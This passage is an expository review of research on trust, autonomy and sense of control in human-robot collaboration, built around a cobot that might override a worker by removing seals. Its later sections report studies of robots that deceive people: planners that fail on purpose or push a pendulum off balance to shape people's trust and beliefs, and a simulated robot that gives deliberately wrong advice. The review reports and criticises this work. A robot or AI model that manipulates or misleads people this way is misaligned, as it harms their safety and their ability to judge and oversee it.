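Average trust fell from 4.04 to 2.71 on a six-point scale, a very large drop (d = 1.53, or about one and a half standard deviations of the change between conditions). Participants also rated how well the task met their need for autonomy, for instance whether they felt able to be themselves. This rating fell from 4.34 to 3.55 (d = 0.89). The severe failure reduced trust more than the mild one, but had no significant additional effect on the autonomy rating. Glawe and colleagues suggest that both failures took away the same choice by leaving only the staircase.

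The message on the screen raised the average trust rating after a failure only slightly, from 2.57 without it to 2.85 with it. That recovered about a fifth of the lost trust. The message also recovered a little over a quarter of the lost autonomy (from 3.43 to 3.68). Some participants may not have read the screen carefully, so a message that people absorb might work better.

A cobot that drops out of a task leaves the person with more to do but doesn't undo their work. A wrongful override leaves them with more to do and undoes their work. It also takes away an option, so the drop in autonomy is relevant, but Glawe and colleagues didn't test whether people react differently when a robot acts against them than when it stops helping.

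### Why a choice is harder to forgive than an error

People may also judge the reason for a failure. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) had 44 students carry out two virtual military missions with a guide who was supposed to detect explosives. Half of the students had a robot guide, and the others had a human soldier. During each mission, a harmless explosion went off a few metres ahead, which the researchers intended to startle the students and damage their trust.

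In one mission, the guide explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said it had advised the quickest route, despite the danger, because they were losing time. The students rated the guide's *ability*, its *benevolence* (whether it acted in their interest) and its *integrity* (whether it was honest and kept to acceptable principles). The table gives the average ratings on a five-point scale.

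| Explanation | Quality | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Perceived ability recovered partly after either explanation. Perceived benevolence and integrity returned almost to their original levels after the error explanation, but after the choice explanation, integrity did not recover and benevolence fell further. The difference between these patterns was large by the usual convention (η² = 0.17), although Kox and colleagues warn that their sample was small for such a complex comparison. They found no difference between the robot and the human guide, possibly because both were characters on a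 screen.

The guide that chose the quick route had confirmed that it put the mission ahead of the student's safety, whereas an error shows a limit in a partner's ability. Kox and colleagues add that the guide revealed this priority only after the explosion, which may have made it seem dishonest. The error explanation had the advantage of including an admission of failure, which may have worked as an apology. Some students also seem to have blamed the sensor rather than the guide that relied on it.

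Every mission in the experiment included an explanation, so some of the recovery in perceived ability, which occurred in both missions, could have come with time. But time alone can't explain why perceived benevolence rose after one explanation and fell after the other.

Kox and colleagues' study doesn't show what people do when they think a partner is capable but doesn't put them first, because the students had to follow the guide throughout. *The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation* (2025) offers indirect evidence by separating cognitive trust, which rests on a judgement of the robot's qualities, from affective trust, which rests on feelings towards it. People with more cognitive trust delegated more tasks to the robot, while affective trust had no significant effect. A worker might therefore keep giving work to a capable cobot even after they stop believing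 it puts them first. If so, a designer who tracked only how much people used the robot would miss this loss of trust.

### Is a wrongful override an error or a choice?

None of these experiments tested a mistaken override, so we can only infer how people would react to one. Suppose the robot mistakes glare for a crack and removes an undamaged seal. The worker might forgive the misreading but still resent that the robot acted without asking, which the designer chose to allow when setting its threshold for overriding the worker.

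The confidence threshold affects which explanation is accurate. If the robot removes seals only when it is 99% sure, a wrongful removal is a rare accident, and the robot can fairly attribute it to the image. If it acts when only 53% sure, nearly half of the seals it removes at that confidence level will be sound. The designer has accepted the loss of those seals in advance to prevent leaking pumps, so the removal is closer to the guide's choice of the quick route.

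The goal behind the override probably matters too. The military guide put the mission ahead of the student's safety. A robot that removes a seal it believes to be cracked is serving the worker's goal of a pump that doesn't leak, so the worker may still see it as more benevolent than the guide. If it removes a sound seal to save the employer a few seconds, it is acting much more like the guide, and an explanation could make matters worse by confirming the robot's priorities.

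After a wrongful override, the robot should first return the seal, because no explanation can make up for work the person still has to repeat. It should then admit that it misread the image and, if it could have asked, that it chose not to. It could address that choice by asking before the next removal, since an apology for the camera does not cover it. These admissions are unlikely to restore trust fully, because even clear information recovered only a small part of the lost trust in the warehouse experiment.

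Designers might be tempted to describe every mistake as a sensor error, because Kox and colleagues found that this explanation restores more trust. That would be misleading if the robot had followed a deliberately low threshold. Kox and colleagues argue that the aim should be calibrated trust, and that losing trust can be a sensible response to what people learn about a partner. For example, a worker who learns that the robot often removes sound seals has good reason to trust it less.

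Explaining the robot's priorities before anything goes wrong may be better. Kox and colleagues expect this to soften the reaction to a harmful choice, though they haven't tested it. In an earlier study, they found that people generally trusted advice more when it came with a stated level of certainty, and lost less trust when that advice turned out to be wrong. A cobot could similarly tell workers at the start of a shift how sure it must be before it removes a seal.

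### From games and speech to a robot's arm

The box game probably makes helpful disobedience look more rewarding than it would be at the tray. Players see their points, so they can tell that the robot helped them. When the robot removes a cracked seal, the worker may never learn that it would have leaked. Showing the worker an image of the crack would make the robot's help easier to see, as it is in the game.

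People kept the final decision in both experiments with spoken corrections, so the results are better evidence about asking than about overriding. If Pepper had opened a different box anyway, the 42 participants who rejected its correction might have trusted it much less, or they might have trusted it more once they saw the right ball inside. We can't tell from the unchanged trust ratings which reaction would have been more common.

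Physical contact and movement add risks that a screen doesn't have. The severe failure in virtual reality reduced trust more than the mild one, although both left the participant with the same work to do. Glawe and colleagues think fear of a collision could have contributed. An arm that reaches quickly past the worker's hand could therefore lose the worker's trust even if it removes the right seal. Glawe and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with real cobots and with people who resemble factory workers, because only three of their participants worked in production.

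People may also adjust their effort once a physical robot starts to intervene. *Robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* describes a follow-up in which participants remotely controlled a real humanoid robot. More autonomous help made the work more efficient, but the operators felt less responsible for the result. A worker who expects the robot to remove bad seals might stop inspecting them, and one who distrusts it might guard the tray or press the stop button. The students in the virtual missions couldn't do any of these things, so their ratings can't show how a factory worker would respond after losing a good seal.

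## How much control will people give up for a faster task?

A worker can trust a robot and still feel that the robot is in charge of the job. Researchers have studied this loss of control mostly with robots that steer, plan or help, and much less with robots that undo finished steps. Their experiments show how much control people feel they lose when a robot takes on more of a task, and sometimes how much time or effort they save. But researchers measure the sense of control in several ways, so their results are hard to compare.

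### How researchers measure the sense of control

The simplest method is a questionnaire. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had people rate four statements, one of which was that a robot arm moved "as if it was obeying my will". Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, used six questions about control, intention, predictability, free will, decision-making and responsibility. A worker could feel little control over how a cobot picks up parts but full responsibility for the finished pump, and an average over the six answers would hide that difference. People also fill in the questionnaire afterwards, so a single rating has to cover both the moment when the arm swerved and the rest of the task, when it moved as expected.

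Researchers can measure people's sense of control without asking about it, by having them judge a delay. In a typical test, a person presses a key, hears a tone shortly afterwards and estimates the time between them. People tend to judge the delay as shorter when they caused the tone themselves, an effect that psychologists call intentional binding. Suppose the real delay is 400 milliseconds, and someone estimates 300 after pressing the key but 380 when nobody presses it. The 80-millisecond difference is the measure of their sense of control.

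This method measures a feeling of control that people may not be able to put into words, while a questionnaire measures their considered judgement. But it needs a brief action with a brief result, and filling a tray involves few of these. It also can't show whether the person had any say in the plan. Yang and colleagues add that recent studies cast doubt on whether such measures predict how people experience a system.

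Researchers haven't settled on a standard version of either method. In their 2026 review of 22 studies, Glawe and colleagues found only two that used the same questionnaire. Five used intentional binding, and two of those didn't subtract a baseline, such as the 380 milliseconds above, from people's estimates. Four of the 22 studies defined neither human autonomy nor sense of agency.

Both methods interrupt the task, so neither works well during one. A robot that adjusts its help to protect someone's sense of control would need a measure it can compute from the control signals. Collier and colleagues proposed such a measure.

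### Steering an arm together with the robot

They studied shared autonomy, in which a system blends the user's commands with its own. Twenty-four people used a joystick to guide a robot arm to a small can, which it then grasped. The computer knew where the can was and always steered straight towards it. It combined the two commands as follows:

direction of the arm = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

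The person alone chose the arm's direction at α = 0, and the robot alone chose it at α = 1. The person always set the speed with the joystick and could stop the arm by letting go, even at α = 1.

Each person grasped the can at five levels of α without knowing which level was active. All four ratings fell as α rose. They differed significantly between every pair of levels except 0 versus 0.25 and 0.75 versus 1. People therefore lost most of their sense of control in the middle of the range.

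Collier and colleagues measured performance by the length of the arm's path, not by time. Paths were shorter when the robot steered more, and people who felt more in control tended to have longer paths (r = 0.52 over 120 grasps). This correlation is weaker evidence of a trade-off than it looks, because more robot steering both shortens the path and lowers the ratings of control. The two would be correlated even if the path had no effect on how people felt. Some grasps with a lot of robot steering had a nearly perfect path and a control rating above neutral, and Collier and colleagues conclude that designers could look for a level of help that preserves both performance and the feeling of control.

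They propose a live measure, the *disagreement angle*, which is the angle between the direction the person commands and the direction the arm moves. Suppose the person pushes straight ahead while the can lies 60 degrees to the left, and the robot's command toward the can is as strong as the person's. The disagreement angle is then 14 degrees at α = 0.25, 30 at 0.5, 46 at 0.75 and 60 at 1.

The idea comes from the comparator model, a theory that people compare an action's result with the one they expected and feel less in control when the two don't match. In the experiment, larger average angles went with lower ratings. But the measure assumes that people always expect the arm to do exactly what they command. Someone who has asked for a lot of help may expect the arm to deviate and not mind.

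The angle would also miss the overrides at the pump tray. If the robot lifts the seal out while the worker is turning to the next bin, the worker is giving no command, so there is no angle to measure. A robot that relied on the angle could undo the worker's steps one after another without detecting any loss of control.

In another part of the study, participants chose α themselves with a dial that started at 0.5. The average setting was at or near that value in 54% of the 192 trials, near 1 in 20%, and 0 in 5%. In two-thirds of the trials, participants didn't move the dial after the start. Collier and colleagues warn that the starting position may have influenced participants, and that turning the dial while steering may have been too much effort. They had also told participants that time didn't matter, so those who turned the dial up probably wanted an easier task, not a faster one.

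People could usually tell two levels of help apart when they differed by 0.2, but not when they differed by 0.1. A designer could therefore raise α in small steps, and users might not notice any single step even though they ended up with much less control.

Collier and colleagues point out that these findings may not apply to disabled people, who may experience control differently. They cite an earlier study in which people with spinal cord injuries used an assistive robot for three weeks. Full robot autonomy took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. They also cite experiments in which more automation increased people's sense of control, so the drop in their own study may be specific to this kind of help.

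### Who programs the household robot

People at home are more likely to tell a robot what to do and leave than to steer it. Yang and colleagues asked 21 people to imagine using four versions of the same household robot. They fitted a statistical model to the participants' ratings, which predicts the following scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Version of the robot | Acts on its own? | Third party involved? | Predicted sense of control |
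|---|---|---|---|
| The user steers it remotely | No | No | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it, then it works alone | Yes | No | 2.5 |
| The manufacturer programs it, then it works alone | Yes | Yes | 1.5 |
| A hired operator steers it remotely | No | Yes | 1.4 |

Involving a third party lowered the rating by 2.0 points, compared with 0.9 for letting the robot act on its own. The two effects aren't additive, because when somebody else is in charge, it makes almost no difference whether that person steers the robot or has programmed it in advance. If the user trusts the operator, the model adds 1.25 points, which brings the operator's robot to 2.6, about level with the one that the user taught.

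Yang and colleagues conclude that people can keep much of their sense of control over an autonomous robot if they program it themselves, but the rating of 2.5 is still below the middle of the scale. The descriptions of the robots also differed in more than who programmed them. Participants read that they could use a controller to take over the robot they had taught whenever they were dissatisfied with its behaviour, while the manufacturer's robot could start chores that nobody had asked for. The higher rating may be due as much to the controller as to the teaching.

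Participants then ranked the robots for eight tasks. Yang and colleagues left two of these out of their analysis because participants had found them confusing. For watering plants and fetching the mail, participants mostly preferred the two robots that worked alone. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies and fetching medication after surgery, they overwhelmingly ranked the robot they steered themselves first and the manufacturer's robot last. One participant wrote, "I only trust myself here". For feeding a dog or playing a board game with an ill mother, most still wanted to steer the robot themselves, but they disagreed about their second choice. Some wanted a human operator so that the mother would feel less lonely, while everyone who mentioned distrusting operators preferred the robot they had taught.

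People's preference for keeping control in risky tasks conflicts with the cost rule, which favours an override more strongly when an error would do more harm. They may be right to want control if they know something the robot doesn't, such as which biscuits contain nuts. But people also make mistakes, as when a tired parent picks up the wrong packet.

This was a survey, so participants did not have to spend extra time to keep control. Steering a robot by remote control through every step of making a sandwich could take a long time, and participants might have ranked it lower after trying it. Some already ranked it lower because they doubted they could control the robot well. The sample was also narrow, with 18 women and three men aged 18 to 34, all recruited at one American university.

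### Who should divide the work

In a factory, the question is often who decides which steps the worker does and which the robot does. Two older studies tested this with real robots, and their participants gave opposite answers.

In the 2015 study *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues asked 24 people to build a Lego model with a mobile robot and a human assistant, fetching and building eight kits of parts. Each participant did the job three times, once dividing all the work themselves, once choosing only their own steps and letting the robot assign the rest, and once letting the robot divide everything. The robot decided the order of the steps every time.

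| Who divided the work | Planning (s) | Assembly (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 315 | 582 | 897 |
| Both | 108 | 564 | 672 |
| The robot | 30 | 520 | 550 |

Participants were more willing to work with the robot again when it divided all the work than in the other two arrangements. The researchers had expected people to prefer sharing the decision. One of the few who disagreed found "something soul-sucking" in taking the thinking away from workers. Others suggested that the robot assign the steps but let people override it when they were bored or overwhelmed.

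Giving up the planning saved 347 seconds on average, but 285 of those were planning time. Participants had to compare the working times of three team members and write the assignments on a blank sheet of paper, which one participant called a headache. Someone who dislikes a chore will hand it over even if that saves no time, so the result doesn't show how much time people would need to save before they gave up control. Participants also weren't asked how much control they felt.

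Another 24 people did the same job with a person in place of the robot, who pretended to plan while the same software produced the schedule. In these teams, who divided the work significantly affected only two ratings, both about the team's performance. Participants may therefore have liked the planning robot partly because it showed a skill they hadn't expected from a machine that took two minutes to fetch each kit.

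Eight years later, Schmidbauer, Zafari and colleagues ran the experiment in *An Empirical Study on Workers’ Preferences in Human–Robot Task Assignment* with 25 employees of an Austrian electronics manufacturer. The job had 18 steps, such as placing a circuit board in a test device, and either the worker or the cobot could do 13 of them. Each employee worked once with the researchers' fixed division of the steps and once with their own, which they made by dragging the steps into lanes on a screen.

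Eighteen of the 25 participants preferred to divide the work themselves, and they felt more in control and more competent when they did. (The article's test statistic for this preference doesn't match its p-value. If the other seven all preferred the fixed division, a standard test gives p = .03, so the conclusion probably holds.) Most also said that in a real team they would have somebody in production divide the work. Four explained that a robot has no experience there.

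| | Gombolay and colleagues | Schmidbauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | People recruited on a campus | Employees of a manufacturer |
| How they divided the work | On paper, among three team members | On a screen, between themselves and a cobot |
| What they got if they didn't decide | A schedule optimised for their own working speed | The four steps that the researchers had not given to the cobot |
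| Instructions about time | Plan and finish quickly | No time goal |
| What most preferred | The robot decides | The worker decides |

Schmidbauer and colleagues attribute the difference to the participants. Their employees knew assembly work and had an interest in how their own workplace would look, whereas a student can only imagine one. That is plausible, but the alternatives differed just as much. In the first study, the robot's decision gave people a tailored schedule, and deciding for themselves took several minutes of calculation. People in the second study got leftover tasks if they left the decision to the robot, and could decide for themselves by moving boxes on a screen. The employees also had no time goal, so they had no reason to care whether their division was efficient. Nobody has varied these factors separately, so we can't tell which mattered most.

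The conflict is also smaller than the preferences suggest. When the employees controlled how the work was divided, they were more satisfied with the process of dividing it, but not with how the work went or with the result. They rated their collaboration with the cobot higher when the division was fixed. They may have liked deciding without believing it made the job go better, which is compatible with what the campus participants wanted when they were trying to finish quickly.

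The employees tended to give the cobot the handling and keep the checking. Before they started, their favourite step was comparing a circuit board with the order list. The robot at the pump tray makes the same kind of comparison before it removes a seal. When it overrides the worker, it therefore takes over the kind of work these employees were least willing to give away, although the worker sees only an arm moving a part.

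### Less effort without less control

Giving people less to do doesn't always make them feel less in control. In *Control Without Control*, Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026) analysed comments from people who had tried two feeding robots that act without commands but adjust to what the person is naturally doing. The researchers call this implicit control.

WAFFLE, the first of these systems, decides when to bring the next bite. The user wears glasses with a motion sensor and a microphone that picks up chewing and speech, and the robot waits while the user is busy. The study's 17 participants, two with motor impairments, also tried a robot that delivered a bite whenever they opened their mouths and one that delivered bites at fixed intervals. The other system, CRAFTT, monitors the user's face and head for signs of discomfort and adjusts how fast the spoon approaches and how close it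 comes. Its 26 participants, none with impairments, compared it with a robot that didn't adapt.

All 11 comments about effort described these robots as less work. Of 30 comments about how intuitive and responsive they were, 24 described a feeling of control. One participant with an impairment said, "I'm in control of the meal". WAFFLE and the fixed-interval robot reduced effort about equally, but WAFFLE better preserved the sense of control. Reduced effort can't explain that difference, which probably arose because WAFFLE responded to the person.

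The comparator model can explain how someone feels in control without giving commands. If the spoon arrives just as the person has swallowed and wants more, the result matches what they expected. The model also explains why the feeling disappeared when the robot misread someone. A participant who was still chewing when the spoon arrived had to keep watching the robot, which brought back the effort the robot was supposed to remove. A few people preferred opening their mouths because that was a clear signal they could send.

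These comments are only suggestive evidence, because one researcher sorted the comments for each study, some of the team had helped build the systems, and only two participants had impairments. The people who tried CRAFTT said only which robot they would keep and why, so the researchers inferred a sense of control from comments such as the robot "respected my boundaries".

People can also feel more control than they have. One participant said of CRAFTT, "I really felt I could stop it with my reactions", but its designers built it to adjust the spoon's speed and distance, not as a stop button. Someone who relies on a grimace to stop the arm may react too late when the grimace doesn't work. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a system could combine implicit control with an explicit safety override for the user, which seems essential for a person who can't push the arm away.

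### Agreeing to a plan and having a step undone

The wider evidence is also mixed. Glawe and colleagues sorted the factors in their 22 studies into five groups, such as how a robot communicates and how well it adapts, and found no group with a consistent effect. In two experiments, people felt less in control when they did a task with a robot than when they did it alone. In a survey of people who had worked with cobots, help that came only when needed was associated with more personal autonomy than constant help or no help. In another experiment, people felt equally in control whether a human or a robot told them what to do, and more in control when nobody did.

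Many of these studies used short laboratory tasks, and Glawe and colleagues call for longer studies in real settings. A worker might enjoy dividing the work on the first day but find it tedious after a month, or accept the robot's plan at first but later resent it. The review covers studies up to early 2024 and leaves out robots that need a human operator, so it doesn't include the kind of shared steering that Collier and colleagues tested.

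Even a longer study would need to include overrides, which most of this research leaves out. People who let a robot divide the work give up a choice before they have made it. They know what they are giving up, can plan around it and lose no finished work. An override, such as the robot taking the seal out of pocket 3, undoes a choice the worker has already made and the work that went into it.

The joystick experiment comes closest to an override. Participants hadn't set the level of help and didn't know what it was, and the arm departed from their commands as they gave them. But the robot was always heading for the same can as the person, and it never put back anything the person had picked up. In the electronics factory, the cobot did correct some mistakes and failures. Schmidbauer and colleagues' ratings cover whole sessions, though, so we can't tell from them how the employees felt about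 those corrections.

A designer could draw the wrong conclusion from either factory study. People who are happy to let a robot plan the whole job may still object when it removes a part they have just placed, because the plan gave them no reason to expect it. An employee who insists on dividing the work may still be glad when the robot removes a cracked seal, because the removal concerns whether a step was done properly, not who does it.

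Yang and colleagues' results suggest that an override would be easier to accept if the worker had taught the robot which cracks to look for and when to act. A later removal would still be an override, but because it followed the worker's own rule, it may feel less like interference than one that followed the manufacturer's. The worker would probably also need a quick way to stop the arm, like the controller in the survey.

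None of these studies measures how many seconds a person would give up to avoid an override, which is the value needed for *k* in the cost rule. Gombolay and colleagues' participants saved 347 seconds, but mostly by no longer doing a chore they were glad to lose, so that figure doesn't show how much time they would give up to keep control.

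## Should the robot's plan include the person's trust?

The cost rule leaves out how an override affects the worker's trust, which can change how the worker acts for the rest of the shift. A planner can allow for this if it estimates the worker's trust and predicts how each action will change it. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) introduces such a planner, the trust-POMDP, which treats trust as a hidden quantity that the robot infers from what the person does.

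### How the trust-POMDP works

A person and a robot arm clear a table that holds three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or picks up the object themselves. The team scores points for each object.

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
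| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

The planner needs a model of how trust changes and how it affects what people do. To build one, Chen and colleagues collected data online from 222 people, who watched videos of the robot, decided each time whether to intervene, and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every object.

The first part of the model predicts the next level of trust:

new trust = α × old trust + β + random variation.

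Each outcome, such as "the robot dropped the can", has its own α and β. In an invented example, a success has α = 0.9 and β = 1, and a failure has α = 0.6 and β = 0.6. A success then raises a trust level of 2 to 2.8, but a level of 6 to only 6.4. A failure lowers a level of 2 to 1.8, and a level of 6 to 4.2. In the real data, too, people with more trust lost more of it after a failure. Trust stayed level or fell slightly when the person intervened.

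The second part predicts whether the person will intervene. Their trust determines *b*, the chance they give the robot of succeeding with the object. If they let it continue, they expect to score

*v* = *b* × (points for success) + (1 − *b*) × (points for failure),

and they let it continue with probability 1/(1 + e^−*v*). The table shows the results for two values of *b*. (In the full model, *b* also depends on the object.)

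| Object | Lets the robot continue, *b* = 0.5 | Lets the robot continue, *b* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 62% | 71% |
| Can | 27% | 80% |
| Glass | 5% | 86% |

Trust therefore matters most for the glass. The robot also learns most about trust from the glass, because someone who lets it continue with the glass probably trusts it, while many people would let it take a bottle even if they didn't trust it. But a version of the model without trust fitted people's choices almost as well, with a log-likelihood of −156.4 against −153.4 for the version with trust. The gain is modest, since the version with trust has more parameters to fit.

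The planner keeps a probability for each level of trust, updates it after every object, and chooses the order that should earn the most points over the whole task. It takes the bottles first, to build trust, and the glass last. Chen and colleagues compared it with a robot that ignored trust and began with the glass, which was worth the most. Both robots always succeeded. The trust-aware robot scored significantly more points, both online with 201 people and in a laboratory with 20. In the laboratory, people intervened 71% less often on the glass with the trust-aware robot, and never on the can.

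Average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots. The planner scored more points by reaching for the glass at a better moment, not by leaving people with more trust overall.

### When the robot does the overriding

In this task, the person overrides the robot by taking the glass it was reaching for. At the pump tray, the robot would override the person, and the model would need more than a new list of actions to cover that case.

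The trust update would have to change first. Anyone can see whether a glass breaks, but a worker who finds pocket 3 empty may not know whether the seal was cracked, so the same correct removal could raise one worker's trust and lower another's. Chen and colleagues also assume that trust depends mainly on the robot's ability. But workers can also learn about the robot's priorities from an override, and people seem to judge priorities separately from ability, as the experiment with the military guide showed.

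The robot would also have less evidence about trust. Each time it reaches for an object, the person can stop it or let it continue, and their choice is evidence of how much they trust it. After a removal, a worker who does nothing reveals as little about their trust as about *k*. Body language could provide some of the missing evidence. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) reports that machine-learning models can use people's behavior near a robot to predict which of its movements they trust. But *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* points out that some people hide their discomfort, for example by smiling at a robot they distrust.

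Finally, the scoring would need to include both a penalty for being overridden (*k* in the cost rule) and the later effects of lost trust. Suppose the robot is 80% sure that a seal is wrong and *k* is 0. With the earlier figures, removing the seal takes 23 seconds on average and asking takes 29.5, so the cost rule favours removal. Now suppose that an unrequested removal is 10 percentage points more likely than a question to lose the worker's trust, and that a distrustful worker spends 100 extra seconds on rechecking before the shift ends. On average, this adds 10 seconds to removal relative to asking, so asking is better.

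Near the end of the shift, a loss of trust can cause little further rechecking, so the robot goes back to removing seals without asking. The planner protects trust only as long as trust will be useful. A designer who wants the robot to treat the worker equally well at 9 am and at 4:55 pm has to build that requirement into *k* or a fixed rule.

### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues then considered a robot that drops the glass nine times out of ten. Each attempt scores −7.8 on average, so the person ought to intervene, but a person who trusts the robot too much won't. The researchers let the planner fail deliberately with any object and reduced the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3 points.

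The robot starts with the can to test the person's trust. If the person intervenes, the planner infers that trust is already low, so the robot doesn't need to fail on purpose. If the person lets the robot continue, the planner infers that trust is high and has the robot deliberately fail with the bottles before reaching for the glass. By then the person trusts the robot less and will probably take the glass themselves.

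A planner that maximises trust does the opposite and starts with the glass. Trust is lowest at the beginning, so the person is most likely to intervene then, which keeps them from seeing the robot fail. If they don't intervene, the robot breaks the glass when it has little trust to lose. This planner hides the robot's weakness, which the planner that maximises performance exaggerates. Over 10,000 simulated runs each, the planner that maximised performance averaged −1.36 points and the one that maximised trust averaged −1.65.

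These are simulations based on a model of how people respond to real failures. No participant worked with a robot that failed on purpose. The model also includes no penalty for dropping a bottle, although somebody has to pick it up.

Both planners did poorly compared with how a robot that could speak would have done. If it said "please take the glass, I usually drop it" and the person did so, the team would score 0 for the glass and up to 2.9 for everything else. Even if the person then took every other object, the total would be 0, which is still better than −1.36. A person who trusts the robot too much has no obvious reason to doubt such a statement. Chen and colleagues explain that their arm couldn't speak, so it used deliberate failures in place of a spoken warning.

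### Unbalancing the pendulum

*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) studies a robot that misleads people about its goal. The paper uses "trust" in a narrower sense, to mean assuming that the robot's actions simply serve its goal and aren't meant to influence anyone.

In the first example, a person and a robot set a table, and each would prefer the other to carry the plates. The robot could bring four plates over two trips. If it brings only one plate, a trusting person infers that carrying is hard for it and fetches two more. The table ends up with three plates, the robot's score rises from 2.4 to 2.8, and the person's falls from 4 to 2. If the person had good reason to think that carrying was easy for the robot and knew that it might be trying to influence them, they would not be fooled, and the robot would bring all four plates.

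Ten volunteers then used a keyboard to balance a simulated pendulum on a moving cart, together with a virtual robot. One version of the robot always helped. The other was also meant to keep the pendulum upright, but it had the added goal of getting the person involved, so at the start it pushed the pendulum further off balance to get them to take over. When it pushed against someone who was trying to steady the pendulum, it undid their work, which is closer to an override than anything in the table-clearing task.

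As intended, the push led people to control the cart for significantly more of the time, but the pendulum stayed upright for significantly less. On a seven-point scale of how much the robot shared the goal of keeping the pendulum upright, people rated the helpful version 5.60 and the other 3.45. They were about equally confident that they understood the two robots, so they had been misled without noticing.

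Losey and Sadigh suggest that such a robot could help in rehabilitation, where a machine that assists too much leaves the patient passive. That is a real problem, but the experiment measured effort during a few trials, not whether anyone got better at balancing. A therapist could also tell the patient that the robot will sometimes make the exercise harder. It is unclear whether the method would still work then, since it relies on the patient drawing the wrong conclusion.

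### When the robot's model of the person is wrong

Losey and Sadigh tested this problem by simulating a person and a robot pushing a table to a goal. The robot first pulled the table the wrong way, to convince the person that it didn't want to make the effort. When the simulated people learned from the robot's actions as expected, the pair did better overall. When they didn't, the pull was wasted, and the robot could do worse than one that simply pushed towards the goal. It was safer for the robot to assume that people learn fast, because it then misled them less.

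A wrong assumption about distrust can do more harm. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that scouts 15 sites for threats and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear. If the robot's planner assumes distrustful people ignore its advice and use their own judgement, the robot advises honestly. If the planner assumes they do the opposite, the robot deliberately gives wrong advice and tries to lower their trust further so that they become more predictable.

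Guo and colleagues ran this planner with simulated people who started with low trust and used their own judgement. The average mission score, which combines injuries and lost time, was −809, compared with −711 for a planner that correctly assumed they would do this. A temporary reward for gaining trust removed most of the deliberate bad advice, but not at the last site, where the robot had nothing to gain from being trusted later.

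### The robot's trust in the person

In *Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Alhaji, Rausch and Prilla (2020) propose that a robot should also estimate how far it can rely on the person. In their example, a worker positions an electric car battery and a cobot loosens its screws. If the worker puts the battery in the wrong way round, the cobot's screwdriver may hit the battery's modules. The robot would judge how far to trust the worker from signs such as whether they are paying attention, follow the safety rules and have prepared the battery correctly.

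Alhaji and colleagues propose, without an experiment, that the robot respond to low trust cautiously, by reducing its speed or force. They don't suggest that it should override the worker more often. Under the cost rule, however, a low estimate of the worker's reliability would have that effect. With *k* = 0 and a worker whose answers are right 90% of the time, removing a seal is better than asking only when *p* is above 0.69. If the robot believes the worker's answers are right only 70% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.44. At *p* = 0.5, it would therefore ask the first worker and override the second, although the evidence about the seal is the same.

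In practice, *p* would change too. A robot that expects more mistakes from the second worker will start with a higher probability that the seal is wrong, so distrust would count twice. The estimate could also become hard to correct, because if the robot scraps the worker's seals before anybody inspects them, it never learns which ones were sound. The robot should therefore let some uncertain choices stand and check the results later, at least where an error would be easy to repair.

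Alhaji and colleagues add that a robot should sometimes trust people less as their trust in it grows, because they may be relying on it too heavily. Overrides could increase that reliance. A worker who trusts the robot stops checking seals, the robot responds by removing more seals, and the worker then has even less reason to check.

They argue that their model would increase human autonomy because people would no longer have to watch the robot constantly. That is plausible for a robot that slows down. But a worker whose low rating leads to more removals would lose autonomy and probably wouldn't know why.

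### Knowing when to ask for help

In more recent work, the robot can also ask the person for help. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) had people supervise a simulated robot that collected objects from shelves. The robot could try to collect an object by itself or ask the supervisor to steer the arm, and the supervisor could interrupt an attempt. A success scored 3 points, a request for help 1, an interruption 0 and a failure −4.

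Researchers fitted a model with only two levels of trust to data from 33 people. For objects behind obstacles, which the robot collected successfully 75% of the time, people let it try in 94% of cases when their trust was high and 43% when their trust was low. Collecting one of these objects restored low trust with a probability of 0.64, but collecting an easy object had no such effect. Asking for help with a difficult object restored trust with an estimated probability of 0.13, but the uncertainty was 0.17, so the true effect could be zero.

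The resulting robot never asks about easy objects. It asks about difficult ones unless it is at least 73% sure that the person's trust is high. In a second experiment with 18 people, this robot had a median score of 84, compared with 69 for a robot that ignored trust and never asked. People also reported more trust in it afterwards.

The planner seems to have gained by predicting interruptions, with little or no contribution from changing people's trust. An attempt at a difficult object earns 1.25 points on average if the supervisor allows it (0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4). Allowing for interruptions, the average is 1.18 points when trust is high and 0.54 when trust is low, while asking always earns 1. Attempting and asking are therefore worth the same when the robot is about 73% sure that trust is high, which is the threshold the planner found. A robot that planned only for the current object would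 behave in almost the same way.

The comparison also leaves out a simpler robot that always asks about difficult objects. Mangalindan and colleagues estimate that, for a robot that ignores trust, the expected score is 1.02 points for trying and 1 for asking, so the two options were nearly equal. Some of the improvement may come simply from asking.

### What to tell people after a failure

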